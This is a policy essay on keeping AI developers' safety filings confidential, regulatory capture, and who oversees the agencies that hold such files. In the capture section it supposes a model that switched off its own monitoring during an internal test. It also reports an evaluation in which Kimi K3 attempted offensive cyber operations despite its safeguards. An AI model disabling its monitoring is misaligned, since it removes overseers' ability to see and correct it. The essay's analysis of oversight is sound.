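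A state could get many technical questions answered without sending the filing. Cal OES, for example, could ask a national laboratory whether a particular answer about a weapon was accurate, without naming the company or the model. The laboratory might guess which company was involved, since there are so few, but it would learn much less than from the full filing.

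## How secrecy between regulators and companies can lead to capture

An agency that deals with a company in private may come to serve the company instead of the public. This is called regulatory capture. It is the reverse of state leverage, because the company steers the officials, but a closed relationship can produce both. For example, an agency might overlook a developer's incident in return for early access to its next model, and nobody outside would know about either favour.

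### How secrecy makes capture easier

Suppose a company tells an agency that its model switched off its own monitoring during an internal test, and blames a configuration error. If the report were public, an outside researcher could reply that other models had done the same thing without such an error. In a confidential system, officials hear only the company's explanation, and they may not know enough to think of another. After several reports like this, they may ask only whether the company has fixed the error, and no longer ask whether it should have been running the model at all.

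Officials also have reasons not to press the company. They will need its engineers' help to understand the next report, and if the company is cooperating voluntarily, it can stop cooperating. The company will complain immediately if an official is too strict, but nobody will complain if the official is too lenient, because nobody else has seen the report.

Regulators can be captured without bribery. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. A confidential reporting office could be useful to AI companies in the same way,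 because the public would know that it existed but not what it did.

### What counts as evidence of capture

Olney's letter is often cited as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that it proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, often just because a company benefited from a rule or had a motive to influence it. By their standard, someone who alleges capture should:

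- define the public interest in a way that others could dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately acted to cause the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it

For the first step, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest could be measured by what a statute was meant to achieve.

Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new system, and weak if regulation still does more good than harm. They also distinguish the older idea of capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

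These distinctions affect what to do about capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as one reason not to create a central AI regulator. But if capture is likely to be weak and corrosive, going without one would give companies more of what they wanted.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an agency can come to depend on a company it regulates. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

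US law lets the FAA delegate safety work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

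The House Transportation Committee published its investigation report in September 2020. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. The report and the settlement describe in detail what was hidden and from whom.

| Information | Who knew | Who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing had expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds | Boeing, and the FAA staff who assessed whether the plane was airworthy | The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed; most airlines and pilots |
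| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic | Boeing, including employees authorised to act for the FAA | The FAA |
| A warning that two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes | Boeing, from 2017 | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |
| Without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime | The FAA, from December 2018 | The public, until December 2019 |

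Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. A jury later acquitted one of the two Boeing pilots of fraud.

This case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Federal law requires the FAA to treat safety as its highest priority, which provides a benchmark for the public interest, and Boeing admitted that its employees had acted deliberately. But Boeing deceived the FAA's training group, which isn't quite the same as capturing it. The group didn't decide to favour Boeing, because it didn't know what Boeing had left out.

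The better evidence of capture is the House committee's account of FAA managers overruling their own engineers at Boeing's urging, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. But an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective. Even on the House committee's account, this was probably weak, corrosive capture, since flying would have been more dangerous without the FAA.

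The last row of the table most closely resembles the problem with confidential AI filings. After the first crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. If the agency had published its estimate of the crash risk, pilots and passengers could have challenged that decision before the second crash.

California depends on companies even more than the FAA did. The FAA set the safety standards that Boeing's employees applied, whereas SB 53 lets developers write their own standards and assess themselves against them.

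### Giving a public-interest group the same information

Regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every violation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pointed out in their 1991 article *Tripartism* that the conditions for cooperation also encourage capture. An inspector who deals with the same company for years learns to trust it, and may trust it too much. Moving inspectors around or limiting their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder.

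To prevent capture, the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposes giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute. If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could act on it. A company would have to win over both the regulator and the group, and other groups could compete to replace one that had become too friendly with the company. In Boeing's case, a pilots' union would have been an obvious candidate, because its members had the expertise to ask about MCAS and a strong reason to do so.

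*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite didn't take the influence of interest groups seriously enough. A group that represents some citizens won't necessarily serve everyone's welfare. A pilots' union might demand training that benefited its members more than passengers, and an AI safety group might exaggerate a danger to attract donors. Companies could also capture such a group. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted some of this. They also concluded that certain forms of capture are desirable, because a regulator that gives a company some leeway may get more cooperation.

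Information is the most important of the three powers, since a group can't negotiate or sue over an incident it has never heard of. The public-records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois withhold this power. The independent experts in Kolt and colleagues' reporting framework would receive much of the information, but they could only advise officials.

### Staff who move between companies and government

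People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, the federal testing centre, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, according to Transformer. Such people may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to work with them again. But if CAISI refused to hire them, it would depend even more on the companies to explain their models.

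Officials also leave for the industry. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 former senior officials who had joined AI companies or related businesses by August. The campaign group soon raised its count to more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI. It defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, consultancies and venture capital firms. The count doesn't show how many officials joined other industries, or whether any of those listed had favoured a future employer while in government.

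People at policy institutes also take jobs at AI companies. According to notes in the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Two other writers went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The study still called for California to get enough information about serious incidents, so there is no sign that these moves softened its advice. Because the moves were disclosed, readers can consider that possibility for themselves, which they can't do for an official who reviews a confidential report.

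People can also lose a job because of their connections to a company. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. A department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Whatever the reason, the removal was an exercise of political control over the agency rather than industry capture.

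### Agencies that depend on voluntary access

CAISI can test unreleased American models only because their developers agree to it. According to NIST, one team at the centre manages the agreements with AI companies and also develops guidelines for the industry. If that team wrote a guideline that a company disliked, it would still need the company's cooperation. The staff may handle this conflict well, but the conflict gives them a reason to be cautious about what they write.

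CAISI has been blunt about a Chinese model. In a letter about the centre, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites a July evaluation by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot isn't among CAISI's announced testing partners, so CAISI had less to lose by criticising it. Outsiders would need to compare CAISI's reports on Moonshot's and its partners' models to tell whether it is equally frank about both, but in June the government stopped it from publishing such reports.

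White House influence over CAISI is better documented than company influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

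Companies can also influence an agency through the politicians who control it. Transformer reports that business leaders were among those competing to influence the President over the suspension of Anthropic's models, and that a White House economic official pushed for more industry-friendly terms.

### Company influence on the reporting rules

The best evidence of industry influence on AI disclosure is the late amendments to SB 53, which, among other changes, made internal-use assessments confidential and narrowed the definition of an incident. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

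That largely meets Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, deliberate and effective action by the industry. It is harder to settle whether the changes went against the public interest. There is a reasonable case for keeping details of unreleased models confidential, but a much weaker one for excluding model thefts that hurt nobody from the definition of an incident. Measuring the public interest by the statute, as Carpenter suggests, doesn't help here, because the alleged capture happened while legislators were writing the statute. Carpenter and Moss also think weakening a rule through elected representatives is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency.

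Broader studies disagree about how far capture has gone. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about the industry's influence. They were more concerned about weak rules than about rules designed to exclude competitors. In nine interviews, experts mentioned companies' control of information, such as withholding details about their models. One expert predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

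In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) are more critical and accuse governments of complicity. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, and found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are good evidence that companies use these techniques, but weaker evidence that the techniques changed a particular policy.

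There is evidence that companies have influenced AI laws, but none yet that an agency receiving confidential AI filings has treated a developer leniently. Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which suited OpenAI, but the law's wording gave the office a plausible reason. Capture of these agencies is still only a risk, but if it happened, the exemptions would keep much of the evidence secret.

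### Open processes and strict bank examiners

Companies can also dominate public proceedings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Companies can use what they publish to shape the rules. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that published company policies, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required documents much like those the companies were already writing.

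In a confidential filing, the company supplies all the evidence, whereas open proceedings at least let others add to it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments sent to US federal agencies about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study did not measure which comments agencies acted on, but earlier research it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

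Supporters of confidential reporting can point to banking, where examiners have long kept their ratings of individual banks secret and have sometimes been strict. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Both kept their ratings confidential, so secrecy alone can't explain why one group was more lenient.

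Bank supervisors have also been lenient at times. *Making Good Financial Regulation* describes finance as an industry where special interests have had disproportionate influence, from high politics down to routine supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had found many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. The public learned about the warnings only after the bank collapsed.

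Bank examiners can demand a bank's internal records and order it to change how it operates. Cal OES has no comparable powers over AI developers, so even a strict official there would have to rely mostly on persuasion.

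## Oversight of the agencies that hold the files

If Cal OES ignored a serious report, or a federal official held back a safe model for political reasons, the public would probably not find out. Legislators, judges, inspectors general and employees might. But most can see only part of the record, and some can neither order the agency to act nor tell the public what they have learned.

### Legislatures

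A legislature can change an agency's powers, cut its budget and question its officials, but it has to know what to ask about. Senator Budd's letter urging the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research cited a Wall Street Journal article as its source for the order to stop publishing. Budd belongs to the President's party, but as a single senator he could only make a request.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, though officials can resist them for years. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. The executive branch fought the subpoena in court, and McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after the administration he had served had left office.

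California's SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to legislators but doesn't require it to. A committee could subpoena the reports if its house authorised it to, but it would struggle to discuss them in private, because the state constitution allows closed committee meetings only for a few purposes, such as personnel decisions, litigation and legislators' own security. Officials would probably have to brief members individually or in small groups.

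Cal OES's anonymised annual report, first due on 1 January 2027, should show legislators whether companies are reporting more incidents, and may show which kinds are most common. It won't necessarily help them judge Cal OES, because the clause, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires information about the incidents the office has reviewed but not about how the office responded. Cal OES could leave out how long its reviews took, whom it warned, and how often it decided that an event fell outside the law, as it did with the Hugging Face breach. Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, so the annual report could omit those too.

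An audit would tell legislators more. The California State Auditor carries out audits that a joint legislative committee requests, and has a legal right to see state agencies' records, including most confidential ones. SB 53 exempts companies' filings only from the Public Records Act, so the exemption should not stop the auditor from reading them. The auditor couldn't publish a company's filing, but could report whether Cal OES had read it promptly and had staff who could understand it. The auditor can't order changes, though legislators can act on the findings.

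### Courts and public-records requests

When an agency refuses a citizen's request for a document, the citizen can sue, and a judge can read the document in private before deciding whether the agency must release it. How much this helps depends on whether the exemption covers a whole class of records, as SB 53's does, or requires the agency to justify each refusal.

| | Whole-class exemption | Case-by-case exemption |
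|---|---|---|
| What the agency must show | The document is one of the listed kinds | Releasing this document would cause a harm that the law recognises |
| Harmless passages | The agency can withhold them | The agency must usually release them |
| Old documents | The agency can still withhold them | The agency must show that the harm is still likely |
| What a judge learns by reading the document | Whether it belongs to the class | Whether the claimed harm is real |

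Under SB 53, a judge who read an incident report and found nothing sensitive in it would still have to let Cal OES withhold it. The office could probably choose to release the report, because California courts generally treat exemptions as permission to withhold records.

Case-by-case rules also produce useful information when the requester loses. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), federal agencies have generally had to give the court a list of the documents they are withholding, with a reason for each. The public knows from the government's list of 30 withheld records that the federal framework for testing AI models is seven pages long. Federal law also exempts some whole classes of records, and the government withheld the framework partly under one such exemption, in the 2015 cybersecurity law.

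SB 53's exemption covers reports that companies and employees submit, but it doesn't mention Cal OES's own letters, staff memos or decisions. A journalist could therefore request a memo explaining why the office took no action on a report. Cal OES might argue that releasing the memo would discourage frank discussion among its staff, but it would have to persuade a judge that this harm outweighed the public's interest in seeing the memo.

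Judges are more cautious about national security. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not inspect classified documents to check whether officials had good reason to keep them secret. Congress reversed this rule the next year, over Gerald Ford's veto. Judges still tend to accept officials' predictions that disclosure would cause harm, partly because the person requesting a document can't see it and so can't point out errors in the government's account.

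Courts can also review what an agency does with its information. The agency must show the court the evidence it had when it decided, and it generally can't add new reasons later. In Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this record "slim". Judge Rita Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, as quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026). Lin could rule on the case because Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and was willing to sue.

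When an agency is too lenient, there may be nobody both willing and able to challenge it in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs states used in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer that benefited from an agency's leniency wouldn't complain about it, and anyone harmed by that leniency would have little chance of getting a court to review it.

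### Inspectors general

An inspector general is a watchdog inside a government department who reports to both the head of the department and Congress. Inspectors general have a legal right to see almost all of their department's records, and they can subpoena documents from companies. They can't order officials to change a decision, so their influence comes mainly from publishing what they find.

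The Commerce Department's inspector general oversees CAISI and recently audited another programme at its parent institute, NIST. Smith (2026), in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*, reports that auditors found a growing backlog in NIST's public database of software flaws, and that NIST was making reforms. An audit of CAISI could establish whether senior officials followed its testers' advice on Anthropic's models in June 2026, without revealing how the tests worked.

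But inspectors general have become less secure in their jobs. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026). They received two-sentence emails that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) shows that the department had only an acting inspector general that December.

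To prevent abrupt dismissals, Congress has required presidents since 2008 to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. After Trump removed inspectors general in his first term because he had lost confidence in them, Congress added a requirement in 2022 for "detailed and case-specific reasons". Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025. Eight of them sued, led by Robert Storch, who had been inspector general at the Defense Department and earlier at the NSA.

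In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law when he fired inspectors general, Law&Crime reported, but she refused to reinstate them. Even if she had, the President could have given Congress notice and removed them again a month later. She held that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

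Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled 6–3 for the President on 29 June 2026. Reyes restarted the inspectors general's case in July and told both sides to prepare for further arguments, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

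*Slaughter* doesn't settle that case, because a duty to give notice and reasons only delays a dismissal. But the ruling helps the government's broader argument. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, had already argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that the Constitution lets presidents remove nearly all executive officials at will, including inspectors general.

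The ruling also makes it harder to create an independent federal AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners from dismissal if their agency writes rules for companies and enforces them. Congress could still require more than a bare majority for each commission decision, so that at least one member from the opposing party would usually have to agree, but the President could dismiss that member.

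Other inspectors general who might oversee federal AI work are also in a weak position. CREW found that 55% of the 38 inspector general posts that presidents fill were vacant at the end of 2025, including the one at the NSA, the agency that decides which AI models are subject to federal review. The new White House AI task force works under the Director of National Intelligence. Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, once advised an earlier director, Tulsi Gabbard.

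Inspectors general may also risk dismissal by doing their jobs well. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) links Trump's removal of several inspectors general to reports that criticised his administration, or to their having passed whistleblowers' disclosures to Congress, as their duties required.

CREW and Public Citizen are campaign groups that often criticise the administration, but figures from the non-partisan Partnership for Public Service also suggest that oversight has declined. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that inspectors general in cabinet departments published 15% fewer audits in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Their staff had shrunk by nearly 20%. Current and former staff told NOTUS that some new inspectors general had promoted the President and his appointees, but the figures don't show that the remaining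 audits were less honest.

The European Union's nearest equivalent, the European Ombudsman, is harder to remove. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU bodies and can inspect their files, including confidential ones. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, and the Commission, which runs the AI Office, can't dismiss them. But the Ombudsman, too, can only make recommendations.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

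Employees can reveal what an official file leaves out. An engineer may know that a company never reported an incident, and a Cal OES analyst may know that a manager told staff to ignore one. The engineer and the analyst have different legal protections.

SB 53 extends California's whistleblower law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. A receptionist at an AI company would therefore be protected if they reported that it had hidden a critical safety incident. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

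The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone working on information security, or only a small safety team. It generally excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. As the institute notes, a danger that might kill 49 people would not qualify.

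An earlier draft of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors and narrowed the definition of a covered employee. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about bad publicity and about insiders revealing trade secrets. The newspaper requested legislative records showing who had influenced the changes, but received only letters sent to committees.

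The final law protects employees who report a missing document or a false safety statement before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore understates the protection when it says the law covers employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. But its comparison with other industries is fair, because federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect both employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

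Covered employees who report a danger may still achieve little. They can take a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but SB 53 doesn't list Cal OES as a recipient. The Institute for Law & AI says that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. If an employee uses the company's internal channel, the company must provide monthly updates, but the Act doesn't require the Attorney General to do the same. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and neither form of protection extends to telling a journalist, so an employee whom the state ignored would have to risk dismissal to tell the public.

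California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against an employee, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. The employee can also sue, but according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law's qualifications and unclear remedies are likely to make lawsuits long and expensive.

The Cal OES analyst has a better option, because state employees can report misconduct or gross inefficiency in confidence to the State Auditor, who can investigate and publish the results without naming the person who complained. This may be the most direct way to learn that an agency is neglecting its files, but Cal OES has only two funded positions for this work, so it could easily guess who had complained.

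### Congress and the intelligence agencies

Congress has long supervised agencies whose work is secret. After a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976 exposed abuses by the FBI, CIA and NSA, both houses set up permanent intelligence committees. Their members and staff can read classified documents and question officials in private, and the law requires the President to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". No state legislature has anything similar for AI.

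Members of the intelligence committees knew about the NSA's collection of phone records, but the committees failed to expose it. From 2006, a secret court ordered phone companies to give the agency records of most Americans' calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Other legislators could ask to read a classified summary of the programme, but in 2011 the House committee didn't share it with the rest of the House before they voted to renew the law the court relied on.

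At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. Senate rules let the committee seek the release of classified information over the President's objection, but most of its members supported the programme, and the committee did not use this power.

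The public learned of the programme that June, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order. A federal review board then found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. The committees had read the files for years without publicly reaching either conclusion. Congress ended the programme that year.

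They did better with the CIA's treatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate committee began a full investigation in 2009, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The staff found that the CIA had interrogated prisoners more harshly than it had admitted and had repeatedly given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about the results. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, and Congress restricted interrogation methods by law the next year.

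This investigation succeeded because staff could compare what the CIA had told Congress with what its officers had written at the time. A briefing from senior CIA officials would not have revealed the difference. But the investigation came too late to protect the prisoners, because the programme had already ended. A newspaper report that the CIA had destroyed interrogation videos prompted the committee's first inquiry. The CIA searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and its director later apologised. The agency and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the main findings. The full report of about 6,700 pages remains classified.

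### Opening files after a deadline

California could keep its exemption for new filings but let it expire. An incident report might become public a year after the company filed it, and an internal-use summary after two years or when the company released the model, whichever came first. Whistleblowers' names would stay secret. Officials could withhold a dangerous passage for longer, but they would have to identify it, explain the danger in writing, and set a new review date.

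*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows why this oversight matters. In 1948, a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted that the report might contain military secrets, although no judge had read it. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and one victim's daughter found it in 2000. It described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. In 2005, a court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even ordinary details of the plane might have been sensitive at the time of the original lawsuit.

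Officials shouldn't be able to extend the deadline for releasing files on their own. In 1992, Congress ordered the release of all government records about President John F. Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the President certified that a delay was necessary. Presidents Trump and Biden postponed the release of thousands of these records. For AI filings, a judge or an independent panel could decide each extension, with advice from a biologist or security expert.

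Companies might write less if they knew the public would eventually read their reports. But news of a two-year-old incident is less likely to drive away customers than news of one from last week, so delaying publication would preserve much of the benefit of confidentiality. Eventual publication would also give officials a reason to handle reports properly, since others could later judge their decisions.

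### Cleared staff and published counts

Legislators could also appoint a few permanent staff, chosen by both parties, to read Cal OES's files. The staff would need background checks, a duty of confidentiality, and enough technical knowledge to notice when a summary left something out. They should be able to compare the office's own notes with the companies' filings, because the CIA investigation depended on a similar comparison. They would also need a way to raise the alarm. For example, a vote by a third of the committee could require Cal OES to publish a short, non-technical account of a problem or explain to a judge why it couldn't.

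Cal OES could publish some figures immediately without revealing any company's secrets. Suppose it announced that in one year it had received 14 incident reports, decided that nine fell outside the law, sent four others to federal agencies, and refused all 11 public-records requests for the reports. Without such figures, legislators might not know to ask why it had rejected so many reports or which agencies had received the four.

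Counts can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. The secret court that approved the phone-records programme received almost 34,000 applications for surveillance orders from 1979 to 2012, according to official figures, and rejected 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp, but its chief judge replied that over three months in 2013 it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications. The separate count of orders for business records also did not show that one order could cover millions of people. The state should therefore count each AI filing it passes on, even if it sends 50 in one batch, and record which agencies received it.

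## Custodians outside government

Most of the people who check a government agency work for the same government. Companies could also give their sensitive safety information to a custodian, a body outside government that holds the information for others and decides who may see it. Officials would no longer be the only outsiders who knew about an incident, and companies would not have to publish dangerous details.

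Whether a custodian deserves trust depends mainly on who pays it, who can make it hand over its files, who can remove its leaders, and what it must publish.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers learn from nuclear energy, which has one of the best-known custodians. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

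That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. They fund it through dues, and a board of industry executives oversees its president. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO tells the plant's owner the rating but doesn't publish it.

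In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained how INPO puts pressure on weak plants. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how each company had scored. The executives cared about their rivals' scores because an accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry. The scores also affected premiums at a mutual insurer that the plants' owners controlled.

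This pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the threat of action by the NRC.

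INPO shares information with the NRC that the public may not see. In 1984, an anti-nuclear group asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had supplied on condition that the NRC keep them secret. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and didn't normally release them. The NRC's power to demand the reports didn't change the outcome. A custodian can therefore keep the government from being the only outsider with the information, even if the public learns nothing more.

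Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Neither body prevented a serious failure at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

A body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be harder for AI developers to set up than it was for power companies. Most American power companies had local monopolies when INPO was founded in 1979, so they lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. A regulator that could close plants also backed INPO, but California can't yet order a developer to shut down a model.

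### Industry groups

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing equivalent in AI, though it doesn't inspect or rate its members. Its sharing agreement lets companies use information from their rivals for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If OpenAI told Google about a way around OpenAI's own safeguards, Google could use the warning to protect its models but not to make them more capable in general.

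The Forum's members fund and govern it. It wants to include other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. In its 2026 account, the Forum says sharing has led to improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a more powerful body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

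Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers and gets most of its money from their fees. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules, reviews its penalties and can remove its officers for serious misconduct. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records. An AI body without similar government oversight would lack much of what makes FINRA accountable.

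Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal involvement in their planned AI safety organization. A Chinese account of the plan, Li's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The organization would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry fear it could shut out competitors.

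A voluntary body may also have to set easy standards to attract members. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways to make developers protect their models from theft. They expected industry-led certification to produce weaker requirements and less consistent compliance than a government mandate, though companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them.

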